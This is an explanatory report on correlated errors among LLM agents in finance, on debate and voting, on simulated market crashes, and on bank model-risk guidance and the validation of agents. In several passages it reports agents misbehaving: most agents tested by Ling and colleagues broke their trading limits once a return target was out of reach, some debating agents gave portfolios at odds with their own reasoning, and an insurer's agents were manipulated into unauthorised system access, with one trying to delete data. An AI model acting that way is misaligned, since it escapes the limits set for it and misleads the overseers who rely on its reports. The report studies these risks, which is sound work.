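The studies define errors differently, so the order of the rows means little. The last column matters more because it shows that, at any of the correlations measured for language models, an unlimited number of models is worth less than three independent ones.

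When models share errors, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model, as a test outside finance shows. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

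Numerical estimates, which are closer to what a stress test needs, have the same weakness. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough estimates. If each model's typical error on a question had been independent of the others', averaging the models' estimates would have cut the error by a factor of almost four, but on one set of questions averaging didn't reduce the error at all.

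### What debate adds to a vote

In a debate, agents read one another's answers and revise their own, so a good argument can in principle correct a wrong majority. *Debate or Vote* (2025) models agents that update their beliefs according to the answers they see. On average, these agents switch away from right answers as often as they switch to them, so debate doesn't raise their expected accuracy. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares this result with a competing theory, in which debate can beat a vote if one agent offers an answer strongly aligned with the truth. The competing theory seems more likely to apply to a calculation, where the other agents can check the working, than to a forecast of next year's bond returns.

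*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on 2,400 questions about knowledge, morals and safety. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds. In a control condition, the copies reconsidered their answers, also for three rounds, without seeing one another's. The study ran both conditions with each of three open-weight models of roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters.

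Debate raised accuracy over a simple vote on the first answers by 1.2 percentage points for two of the models and by a statistically inconclusive 0.5 points for the third. It also made all three copies agree on a wrong answer more often than in the control, by 3.1 to 7.4 points. A committee that is reassured by unanimous answers would therefore be misled more often after a debate.

Longer debates removed almost all the independence. On questions where the copies initially disagreed, three debaters were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 without communication. When the copies started split two to one and all three ended in agreement, the minority copy had switched to the majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time.

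The written record of a debate can also mislead a reviewer. Batra and colleagues examined cases in which an agent changed its answer during a debate. They made the agent answer right after it read the other agents' messages, before it wrote any reasoning. In 49% to 65% of these cases, depending on the model, the agent already gave its new answer. Much of the reasoning that followed therefore supported a choice the agent had already made.

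There is less evidence from finance, but it is similar. *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (2026) ran debates between agents acting as an economic analyst and a risk manager for 17 periods from 2021 to 2025, and a judge chose the portfolio. In ten of the runs, agents proposed portfolios that didn't match their own reasoning. In seven, they ignored criticism or stopped revising. Under severe market stress, agents drifted towards splitting the money equally, whichever language models they used.

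Some designers try to force disagreement. *FinCom* (2026), a simulated investment committee, requires each agent either to criticise the earlier reasoning or to support it with new evidence. This should reduce unsupported agreement, but an agent could satisfy the rule by finding more evidence from the same calm decade of bond prices.

A firm can avoid some of the damage by recording each agent's answer before that agent is given the others' answers. If two agents initially estimate VaR at 8 million and a third estimates it at 13 million, the committee should see those initial estimates, even if all three agents later agree on 8 million.

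### When many investors use similar models

Shared errors matter more when many firms act on them, because the firms' trades then move prices. Ross and colleagues simulated a market for one stock whose true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the rest were agents built on a single language model. Across simulations, the agents' share of the market ranged from 0 to 100%.

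When the agents had accurate information, their agreement was useful because adding more of them brought the price closer to the true value. This held for Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, with five runs in each condition. When every trader was an agent, the average gap between price and value was 1.3 to 2.1.

In a second test, every agent read eight comments per round, all claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. In markets with only agents, the pricing error was five to seven times as large as in markets with only random traders. The researchers ran each condition three times, with the same two Claude models and a Gemini 2.0 Flash model.

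The comments also told agents to trade on the lower value, so the test partly measured whether they followed instructions. Because every agent read the same comments, their errors would have been similar even if the models had little in common. The test shows that a shared source can turn helpful agents into harmful ones. It is much weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title that more capable models do more harm, because three models are too few to establish that.

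### Four hundred agents in a falling market

Agents can also make a crash worse by reacting to the price itself. Wang and Saxena found that their three language models reacted differently to price changes: DeepSeek-v4-flash often sold after a steep fall if the holding was already losing money, Gemini-3.5-flash sometimes sold and sometimes bought, and GPT-5.6-luna did not react to price changes alone.

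They then built a market in which hundreds of simulated agents followed these measured habits, each deciding once every four minutes. A large outside seller pushed the price down 9.2%, about the size of the 2010 "flash crash", when US share prices plunged and recovered within the hour. With 400 agents that behaved like DeepSeek, the price fell 17.3%. With Gemini's habits it fell 10.8%, and with Luna's the fall stayed at 9.2%. Each figure is an average of 50 runs.

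The table shows how different changes affected the crash with 400 agents, starting from DeepSeek's habits.

| Change to the market or agents | Average deepest fall |
|---|---|
| None | 17.3% |
| Five types of investor | 14.1% |
| Each agent decides on its own schedule, every 1 to 10 minutes | 13.3% |
| The trading pause that US exchanges use | 12.9% |
| Three language models mixed | 12.8% |
| Automatic halts and loss limits outside the model | 9.2% |
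| No agents at all | 9.2% |

Mixing the three models helped, but no more than averaging their separate results would suggest. The falls averaged 12.4% when each model ran alone, close to the 12.8% for the mixture. The benefit came from including a model that didn't sell, and a firm can't count on having one.

Either the halts or the limits alone were enough to remove the agents' effect in this crash, even though the agents were still just as alike. The halt froze new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, without waiting for a language model to respond. The limits capped each position and stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3%.

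When a 3% loss triggered a sale instead of a stop, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because each round of sales pushed more agents past their limits. In an hour without any shock, 400 agents with Gemini's habits also triggered an average of 2.4 unnecessary halts.

Published designs mostly lack such controls. None of the 15 papers describes a way to stop trading without waiting for a language model, and none of the seven code releases enforces a loss or position limit outside the model. The QuantAgent paper describes a risk agent and an automatic stop, but its released code contains neither. These designs are research prototypes, so a brokerage that builds on one may add its own limits.

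### How far do the simulations apply to real markets?

Both simulated markets contain a single asset with a known value, and fixed rules turn orders into prices. Real markets have professional traders who adapt, and some of them profit by buying when others panic. In Wang and Saxena's market, doubling the demand from traders who buy when the price is below the asset's value cut the price drop with 400 agents from 17.3% to 8.6%. But it also cut the drop without agents to 4.6%, so the drop was still nearly twice as large with agents.

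Real firms also differ in their data, mandates and holdings, so their trades might move together less than those in Ross and colleagues' simulation. The simulated trades moved together largely because the agents all started with the same portfolio and reached the limits of their cash or shares at similar times.

But a market with several models can still get most of its orders from one of them. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, built markets from equal numbers of Llama, Qwen and Mistral agents with varied mandates. In one experiment, when they changed a layoff announcement from factual to explanatory wording, Mistral's share of the orders rose from 17.5% to 57.4%, although it still made up a third of the agents. Counting the models would have overstated the variety of opinions behind the price.

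Agreement among models is most fairly compared with agreement among people, who also copy one another. Li and Bandyopadhyay cite a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee in which LLM agents relied more on their own information and herded less than the financial professionals in the original study. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), agents kept prices closer to fair value than human traders usually do in the same kind of experiment, but their final portfolios were more alike than people's, which fits the concern about shared errors.

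These results make it doubtful that agents are worse than people in ordinary conditions, but they don't rule out a rare event in which many agents are wrong at the same time. Nobody has measured such an event in a real market, so its likelihood is unknown.

### Getting a more independent second opinion

The easiest way to make the errors of several copies of one model less correlated is to give the copies different roles. When Begin and colleagues assigned ten copies roles such as sceptic and domain expert, the correlation between their errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44, with no detectable loss of accuracy. The ten copies were then worth about two independent agents, up from 1.6.

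Giving agents different data can remove errors that remain after a change of model. Ross and colleagues show this by splitting the shared error into a part from the model family and a part from what every agent reads. Mixing families reduces only the part from the model family. Analyst reports are one source of the other part. *Fin-Bias* found that models followed an altered analyst rating about 30% of the time on average, so two models that read the same report could easily repeat its mistake. The pension fund's second agent should therefore retrieve the holdings and price history itself, ideally from another vendor, and finish its work before it sees the first agent's memo.

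Having a second agent use a different method helps when the error comes from the first agent's method. If the first agent runs an ordinary stress test, the second could run a reverse stress test, which is less likely to repeat the first agent's assumption that bonds will rise.

The most independent check may be an ordinary program, rather than a language model, that calculates the fund's VaR from several fixed historical periods, including years when shares and bonds fell together. Banks call such a comparison model a challenger. The program would make its own mistakes, but it wouldn't share a language model's tendencies or misread a filing.

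The program doesn't have to be as accurate as the agent. Suppose two language models each have an error variance of 1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.48. The average of their estimates has an error variance of (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.48) / 4 = 0.74. Replacing the second model with a program whose errors are independent and have a variance of 1.9 lowers this slightly, to (1 + 1.9) / 4 = 0.725, even though the program's error variance is almost twice that of the model it replaces.

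## What is model risk management, and do its rules cover LLM agents?

Model risk management is the set of practices banks use to avoid losses from models that are wrong or misused. The habit of checking one model against another comes from these practices. US bank regulators wrote the best-known guidance on model risk management in 2011, and in April 2026 they replaced it with looser guidance that does not cover LLM agents.

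### Where the discipline came from

Supervisors at first dealt with model risk piecemeal. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997 and on validating risk models in 2000. Broader guidance came only after the 2008 financial crisis.

The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces the broader guidance to the crisis. Banks had relied on models that underestimated correlations in extreme conditions, and too few independent people had challenged those models. The pension fund's agent made a similar mistake when it took a correlation of −0.3 from the wrong years.

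The law firm memo *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026) gives a more ordinary reason. Banks were using more models, partly because of recent changes to the rules on how much capital they must hold against losses. Both explanations can be true. A bank whose own model helps determine its required capital has a reason to prefer a model that produces low risk estimates.

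### The 2011 guidance

Bankers usually call the 2011 guidance SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve letter that introduced it. The Federal Reserve and the OCC defined a model as a quantitative method that uses theories and assumptions to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". The definition included methods that used expert opinions as inputs, as long as the output was a number.

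An agent's VaR estimate of 8 million fits this definition. Its advice to keep the 60/40 split is harder to classify because it is a judgement in words. But under the guidance, a model also included the reporting of estimates in a form that a business can use, which is roughly what the agent's memo does.

The guidance named two sources of model risk, error and misuse. A model with an error gives inaccurate results even when people use it as intended, as with the agent's wrong correlation. Misuse means applying a sound model to a question it can't answer. The pension fund's committee would be misusing a correct 95% VaR if it took the figure as the most the fund could lose.

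The guidance's main defence against model risk was effective challenge, which means critical review by informed, independent people with the power to get changes made. Reviewers may keep quiet about problems if they report to the person who built the model, and their objections may be ignored if they lack influence. To encourage independence, the guidance suggested tying reviewers' pay to the quality of their reviews.

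Much of this challenge happens during validation, the independent check that a model is fit for its purpose. Validators examine whether the model's design makes sense, monitor whether the model keeps working as conditions change, and compare its forecasts with actual results. For the pension fund, examining the design should reveal that the agent left out the pension obligations, which might take years to discover by comparing forecasts with results.

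The guidance also told banks to keep an inventory of their models and to review each one at least once a year. It told boards, or people acting for them, to approve their banks' policies annually.

Banks with good written procedures could still use bad models. In early 2012, less than a year after the guidance came out, JPMorgan adopted a new VaR model for a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay. The model roughly halved the portfolio's measured risk, and the bank's internal reviewers approved it. JPMorgan's own report (2013) found that a spreadsheet behind the model divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the market look less volatile than it was. The portfolio lost about $6 billion that year.

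### The April 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, withdrew the 2011 guidance and issued a new version. The Federal Reserve calls it SR 26-2, and the OCC announced it in Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The table shows the main changes, most of which Sullivan & Cromwell describe.

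| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Almost any quantitative method that produces estimates | Only "complex" methods, not simple arithmetic or most fixed-rule software |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention, since the guidance came earlier | Outside the scope |
| Reviews | At least once a year | No set frequency |
| Reviewers | Detailed advice on independence, including pay | "Sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" |
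| Boards | Specific duties, such as approving policies annually | Clear roles and accountability in general |
| Models from vendors | Evidence from the vendor, independent validation and contingency plans | Understanding the model, monitoring it and checking its results |
| Size of bank | No threshold from the OCC or Federal Reserve | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| Banks that don't comply | Unclear consequences | No supervisory criticism for that alone |

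The new text gives banks more help deciding which models need attention. A model's materiality depends on its purpose and on its exposure, meaning how much the bank's decisions rely on its output. A bank might only need to list an immaterial model and watch for changes that would make it material.

Some of the apparent loosening had already happened in 2025, when the OCC told community banks that the old guidance didn't require them to validate their models every year. The agencies also say the new guidance may be relevant to banks below the $30 billion threshold if they have many complex models.

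### What the exclusion means in practice

The agencies say they left out generative and agentic AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". Other kinds of AI, such as a machine-learning model that estimates the chance of default, remain in scope.

Banks must still manage the risks of their agents. The guidance recommends that they apply their general risk management to any tool it doesn't cover. According to a footnote, supervisors may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The agencies won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, so having a model in scope puts less pressure on the bank than the term suggests.

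The exclusion can split a single analysis into parts that fall under different guidance. Suppose a bank's agent estimates VaR by running a GARCH model. The guidance covers the GARCH model because it is a complex statistical method, but it doesn't cover the agent that picks the years of data and writes the memo. A program that sells assets whenever VaR exceeds a fixed limit probably isn't a model under the new definition either. A bank could therefore follow the guidance and validate the calculation without ever examining the agent's choice of years, even if that choice made the result wrong.

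In April the agencies promised that they would "in the near future" issue a request for information on model risk that would cover generative and agentic AI. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a mid-November account of the regulatory background, doesn't mention such a request, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the agencies hadn't issued it by then.

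Meanwhile, supervisors had begun asking banks about agents directly. According to a Reuters report of 13 October, published in Khaleej Times as *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), the three agencies asked what limits banks place on agents, who approves and monitors their actions, how a bank can shut them down, and whether it can audit their decisions. The report relies on unnamed sources, and its examples mostly concern cybersecurity rather than investment. The sources said the agencies were gathering information and not yet telling banks what to do.

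### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, a framework for examiners who assess banks' use of AI. Its title uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. US federal agencies adopted the term in this sense after an executive order that autumn (Legal 500, *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk*, 2026).

The framework has 16 components grouped under six pillars. The descriptions in the table's second column follow National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*, and the third column applies them to a hypothetical agent that estimates a bank's VaR.

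| Pillar | What examiners consider | Example for a VaR agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the agent has permission to do | It may read holdings and prices but not place orders |
| Risk | The consequences if its output is wrong | A VaR that is too low leaves the bank with too much risk |
| Control | Safeguards against unauthorised or unsafe actions | Software blocks any tool call that isn't on a list |
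| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable | A named risk manager approves the choice of historical period |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and recover | Staff can switch off the agent and return to an older model |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Independent staff repeat the tests after each update |

When dealing with autonomy, the framework first considers the harm an agent could do rather than how advanced the agent is. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) gives the OCC's example of a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions, which may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

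Examiners may place each use in one of four tiers, based on factors such as whether the bank can reverse a decision and how much the agent does on its own. Tier 1, the most critical, includes real-time credit decisions. Tier 2 includes messages that an agent sends to customers unprompted. Tier 4 is for tools that humans fully control and that handle no sensitive data. The tiers have no scoring formula or fixed set of controls, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026).

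An agent can become riskier without any change to its model. Steptoe points out that new permissions or access to more data may be enough. The pension fund's agent became riskier in this way once its VaR estimate could trigger asset sales.

The OCC also suggests that banks write down each agent's purpose in testable terms. A bank might record what data the agent may use, what it may do alone, and when it must abstain or ask a person. Examiners may treat an action outside that purpose as a control failure, even if the result looks reasonable. An agent approved for internal research may need another review before anyone uses its output for decisions. This matters in investment research because an analyst's rough note can easily end up in a client's recommendation.

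The framework's criteria for human oversight are whether the people in charge have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. The pension fund's committee would have enough authority but not enough information, because the memo doesn't mention the choice of historical period.

According to the framework, validating a system once may not be enough if its answers vary from run to run or its behaviour changes with a new prompt or vendor update. A vendor may also change an agent's capabilities without the bank noticing. The OCC leaves banks to decide how to retest such a system.

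National Law Review says records should let a bank reconstruct an agent's significant actions, and it advises banks to be able to preserve prompts and activity logs after an incident. The word "actions" is slightly awkward for decision support. The pension fund's agent took no action that harmed anyone, but it chose a data series, and a log of only approvals and transactions would miss that choice.

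All of this is advice to examiners. The OCC states that the framework creates no new requirements and that it doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. But examiners may refer to it during examinations, as Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) notes, so a sensible bank will want good answers ready. (Law firms wrote most of the published commentary, and they earn money by helping banks prepare.)

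### Was it right to leave agents out?

Supporters of the April exclusion argue that regulators designed the old guidance for statistical models that behave the same way each time, and that applying it to language models created uncertainty and delayed careful projects. American Banker reports that the American Bankers Association, the industry's main lobby group, welcomed the change for this reason. Rules written too early can also outlast the technology they describe. For example, an annual review would be of limited use for an agent whose underlying model changes every few months.

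The same article accepts that the old guidance was a poor fit for agents, but objects that the agencies stopped applying it to them without providing a replacement. Under the old approach, each model had a named owner and an independent validator. When agents work in sequence, each using the previous one's output, it is less clear who is responsible for the result. The article argues that examiners will still ask a bank how it challenges its agents, and that the bank will have no agreed standard on which to base its answer.

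The critics have the better argument, given the text the agencies issued. It has no review schedule and no enforceable standard, so including agents would have imposed few lasting requirements. The agencies could have kept the broad requirement for effective challenge without specifying the methods.

The best reply is that guidance rarely stays optional in practice. The 2011 text was formally non-binding too, but it tied many provisions to "supervisory expectations", and banks couldn't be sure what would happen if they ignored those expectations. A bank that remembers this might read any mention of agents as an instruction to validate them like credit models, despite the disclaimer.

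The OCC's November framework fills part of the gap. It gives banks a good idea of what questions to expect, but not of which answers are good enough. It also applies only to institutions the OCC supervises. Mayer Brown describes the OCC as the first federal bank regulator to publish an AI-specific framework, though state bank supervisors had published their own in September.

### The Financial Stability Board's practices

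The broadest statement from outside the United States is the Financial Stability Board's final report of 15 October 2026, which sets out 12 practices for firms using AI. Four concern governance across the firm, and eight concern individual uses of AI, from choosing a system to monitoring it. The practices, all listed in DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), include assessing the risks of each use before and after deployment, keeping data accurate, and managing dependence on outside AI providers. They are not binding, and firms may adapt them to their size and risks.

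The final version goes further on agents than the June draft. It says firms should define in advance when an agent needs human approval. The strength of human oversight should depend on the use's importance and risk, and on the system's autonomy, complexity and explainability, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026).

TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) reports that the June draft's example of such a condition was a financial transaction above a certain size. This works for agents that trade, but not for the pension fund's agent, which recommended no transaction. A trigger for decision support would have to depend on something in the analysis, such as a VaR that changes by more than a third when the agent uses another historical period.

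The board also dropped a suggestion that firms could treat agents as "synthetic employees" and adapt their personnel controls to them. It now warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways, CNA reports. The change is sensible because a manager can usually assume that an employee who respects a limit in ordinary months will at least hesitate to break it in a bad one. Most of the agents that Ling and colleagues tested readily broke their limits once the return target was out of reach.

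One of the report's case studies also shows that well-meant instructions aren't enough. A large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files.

In the international consultation on the draft, respondents repeated the American argument. The Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body for large banks, asked the board to keep to general principles and warned against turning the practices and case studies into prescriptive rules (GFMA, 2026). Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, found the draft clearly written but complained that a non-binding "menu" leaves firms unsure what regulators expect of them. The final report remains voluntary, but it may still affect supervision because, as Mondaq's *The FSB's Sound Practices For Responsible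 AI Adoption* observes, the practices bring together expectations that were already emerging among major regulators.

### Rules in other countries

Some national regulators treat agents, or AI in general, as part of model risk. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) set out its approach in *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, 2023). Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published its final Guideline E-23 in 2025. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed separate guidelines on AI risk that year. The European Union relies on two general laws, the AI Act and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers financial firms' technology and its suppliers.

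| Place | Rule | Legal force | Start | Are agents covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | SS1/23 | Supervisory expectations for banks that use their own models to set capital | 17 May 2024 | Probably, because a model's output may be words as well as numbers |
| Canada | E-23 | Supervisory expectations for federally regulated banks and insurers | 1 May 2027 | Yes, if the agent meets a definition of "model" that includes AI methods |
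| Singapore | MAS proposal | Guidelines | 12 months after the final version, as proposed | Yes, explicitly |
| EU | DORA | Binding law | 17 January 2025 | Yes, as part of a firm's technology |
| EU | AI Act | Binding law | In stages from February 2025 | Yes, but its high-risk financial uses concern lending and insurance, not investment research |

Whether the rules cover an agent depends more on how they define a model than on their legal force. Under the British wording, a bank would struggle to argue that an agent's memo isn't a model output just because it is prose. A bank that works in New York and Toronto could have an agent that falls outside the US guidance but, from May 2027, inside Canada's. The bank may find it easier to apply the stricter approach everywhere than to keep two sets of procedures.

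### Duties that apply to any investment advice

The bank guidance doesn't directly cover the pension fund, or most of the asset managers and retail platforms that use agents. Those firms instead have duties to their clients, which apply whether a person or a program prepares the advice.

In the United States, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 makes an adviser a fiduciary, who must act in the client's best interest. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2019 interpretation, the adviser must understand the client's objectives well enough to give suitable advice. Brokers have a similar duty under Regulation Best Interest when they recommend investments to retail customers. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, confirmed in Regulatory Notice 24-09 (2024) that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology.

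The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) took the same position on 19 October 2026, when it published examples of good and bad practice. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the FCA plans no new rules for AI. Firms remain responsible for the results their customers get under the existing Consumer Duty, and senior managers must take reasonable steps to understand the AI risks in their areas.

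The FCA found that some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them. When problems appeared, staff had no clear way to report them or to challenge a decision. Other firms assumed, without testing, that customers would understand what an AI tool had written. One firm did better by testing AI-assisted replies to complaints on a sample of customers before using them. For investment advice, such a test would have to measure what customers understand and choose, because satisfaction was a poor guide to the quality of advice in the experiments on advisers.

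These duties concern the advice a client receives rather than the process that produces it, which model risk management covers. A firm can therefore breach them even if its agent passed every validation test. Suppose an agent recommends holding 30 percentage points more in stocks because a saver ticked a different box on a questionnaire. The firm would have to justify that recommendation by the saver's circumstances, and would need a record of what the agent knew about the saver and how each fact affected the advice.

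## Which model risk practices work on agents, and which must change?

Banks already record what their models do, and they can extend this to an agent's advice without much trouble. Other practices are harder to transfer because banks developed them for models that give the same output for the same input, make many comparable forecasts and stay the same until somebody changes them.

| Practice | What it assumes about a model | Does an agent fit? |
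|---|---|---|
| Inventory and risk tiering | It has an owner, a version and a stable purpose | Partly, because its tools and uses can change without a new version |
| Review of conceptual soundness | Its method exists before it runs | Rarely, because it chooses much of the method during the task |
| Outcomes analysis | It makes many forecasts of the same kind | Yes for a daily VaR, no for one-off advice |
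| Ongoing monitoring | The same input gives the same output | Only loosely |
| Challenger models | Another method can do the same job | Yes, for individual calculations and tests |
| Effective challenge | Informed reviewers can find its errors | Uncertain |
| Control of vendor models | The vendor explains and announces changes | Not always |
| Limits on use | People keep to the approved use | Only if software outside the agent enforces the limits |

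### Listing agents by what they can affect

A model inventory lists a firm's models, with an owner, a version and a purpose for each. An agent needs a longer entry, because its behaviour also depends on its prompts, tools, data sources and permissions. The entry should name every person and program that uses the output.

Risk tiering determines how much checking each model gets. For an agent, the firm should assign a tier to each use. Suppose the pension fund's agent reports a VaR of 8 million when the correct figure is 13 million. In a background note, the mistake might waste an analyst's afternoon. In a memo to the investment committee, it could support the wrong split between shares and bonds for a year. In the program that sells assets automatically, it would prevent a sale that nobody knew was due. The agent should therefore have three entries in the inventory, with the strictest tests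 for its use in automatic selling.

### Reviewing a method the agent hasn't chosen yet

A validator can review the conceptual soundness of a GARCH model by reading its equations before anyone uses the model. But an agent may not choose its method until it has the request and the data, and it may choose a different one next time.

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, measured how far these choices can differ. They gave 150 agents, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the same ten years of trading data on an S&P 500 fund and asked them to test six hypotheses. For growth in trading volume, the middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. Almost all the variation came from whether an agent counted volume in dollars or in shares. Among agents that used the same measure, the middle half fell within 0.25 points. Both measures are defensible, so a reviewer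 who read only one report might have found nothing wrong.

A validator can instead review the choices the agent could make. The firm can make the most important ones itself, such as which historical periods to use and whether to include the pension obligations, and leave the rest to the agent.

Gao and Xiao also built a system that tests many choices at once. One agent lists the defensible ways to do an analysis, and a second rejects invalid ones before any results exist. A third runs the rest, and a fourth reviews the work and can block it. They applied the system to ten published studies. Each application took hours of agent time and cost tens of dollars. Five of the ten studies included an explicit assurance that the result was robust, but the study's own data didn't support it.

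For the pension fund, a system like this would report that VaR ranges from 8 to 13 million depending on the period. It could still miss a method, since the agents in the first experiment explored fewer methods than human teams had.

### "Benchmarks Are Not Validation"

A sound method can still fail because of the system around it, for example if a search tool returns last quarter's holdings. Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, argue that a financial firm should therefore validate the whole application before using it, however well its language model scores on benchmarks. They divide the work into five pillars:

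- data, including whether the documents and test cases suit the intended use;
- model design, including the choice of model, prompts and search method;
- performance, including accuracy, use of evidence and passing uncertain cases to a person;
- model use and governance, including responsibility for the system and control of changes;
- IT architecture and implementation, including how the system copes with heavy use, outages and security threats.

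For agents, they recommend tests that use different amounts of internal information. A black-box test covers only the request and the final answer, so the pension fund's memo might pass. A grey-box test also includes some internal information, such as the documents the agent retrieved. A white-box test covers the full trace, including the inputs to each tool call, so it would show which years of prices the agent requested.

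In a replay test, the validator reruns a task with one part fixed or replaced. If the validator supplies the right price history and the VaR is then correct, the original fault was in retrieval, and a better language model might not fix it. If the VaR is still wrong, the fault lies in a later step.

Payzun and colleagues accept LLM judges as one source of evidence, but list 19 weaknesses. A judge may favour the first of two answers, the longer one, the one with confident references, or the one from its own model family. Several judges can also agree on a wrong answer because they share a blind spot. Payzun and colleagues recommend explicit scoring criteria, a fixed version of each judge, and calibration against human-rated answers. If judges disagree strongly, the case should go to an expert instead of being settled by an average score.

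This position paper reports no experiments and offers no evidence that systems validated this way fail less often than systems chosen by benchmark score. The researchers work for Prometeia, which has validated such systems for financial institutions, so they have a commercial interest in thorough validation. Their framework is most useful as a list of places to look for faults.

### Where outcomes analysis works

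Outcomes analysis compares a model's forecasts with what happened, and it is very well suited to a bank's daily VaR. Losses should exceed a 99% one-day VaR on one day in a hundred, or about 2.5 times in 250 trading days. The Basel Committee's backtest counts these exceptions. Up to four put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone, where supervisors presume that the model is faulty. In a given year, a sound model has about an 11% chance of landing in the yellow or red zone through bad luck, and about a 1 in 4,000 chance of landing in the red zone.

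This test would probably catch the pension fund's mistaken correlation. If the fund calculated a daily 99% VaR with a correlation of −0.3 when the true figure was +0.5, it would underestimate volatility by about a quarter. Assuming returns follow a bell curve, losses would then exceed the VaR on about 4% of days, or about ten times a year. Within a year, the model would have a 97% chance of leaving the green zone and a slightly better than even chance of reaching the red zone.

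The fund actually asked for a single one-year VaR at 95%. Losses should exceed a correct figure in one year out of 20, and would exceed the agent's figure in about one year out of nine. Telling these two rates apart would take decades of results. The advice to keep the 60/40 split is even harder to test, because one good year doesn't show that it was sound. Combining it with the agent's other recommendations doesn't help much, since those concern different clients, questions and periods.

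A validator can partly solve this problem by separating repeated calculations from one-off advice. The firm can backtest the VaR every day as long as the agent always uses the same method. Otherwise, the 250 days would test a mixture of methods. To test the advice, the validator can write requests with known answers. One might involve a fund with inflation-linked bonds, and another a holdings file that is three months out of date.

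### How many test cases are enough?

If an agent has an error rate of p, the chance that it gets n independent cases right is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, a firm needs enough cases that an agent with a 1% error rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

The firm therefore needs 299 cases without an error. If the agent makes one error, the number rises to 473. The firm would need 59 error-free cases to claim that the error rate is below 5%, and 2,995 to claim that it is below 0.1%.

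These numbers hold only if the cases are independent and resemble the agent's real work. Suppose the firm asks ten questions about each of 30 funds, and errors on the same fund have a correlation of 0.2. Each set of ten counts as only 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 3.6 independent cases, so the 300 questions count as about 107. That is enough to claim only that the error rate is below about 3%. Repeating a question shows how consistent the agent is but doesn't add independent cases.

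The result applies only to the version tested. A new language model, a reworded prompt or a different search tool can change the agent's answers, so the firm can't assume that the 299 successes still count after such a change.

### Does the agent give the same answer twice?

In ongoing monitoring, firms usually treat a change in a model's output as a sign that the data or the model has changed. An agent's output can also change by chance, so a firm has to measure this random variation before it can tell whether the data or the agent has changed.

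Language models' answers to narrow questions vary little from run to run. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a model made three forecasts from each of 6,075 survey responses, and about 96% of the variation in the forecasts came from differences between the responses. Average test scores vary even less. *QuantEval* (2026) tested three models on financial questions and reasoning, and the standard deviation of their average scores across three runs was less than half a percentage point. However, an average can stay the same while the model gets different questions wrong each time.

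Open-ended analysis is less consistent. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) had agents look for a way to forecast returns in simulated data. When the same agent analysed the same data twice, its two conclusions disagreed 12% of the time for Claude Opus 5.5, 15% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 20% for GPT-6.1 Terra.

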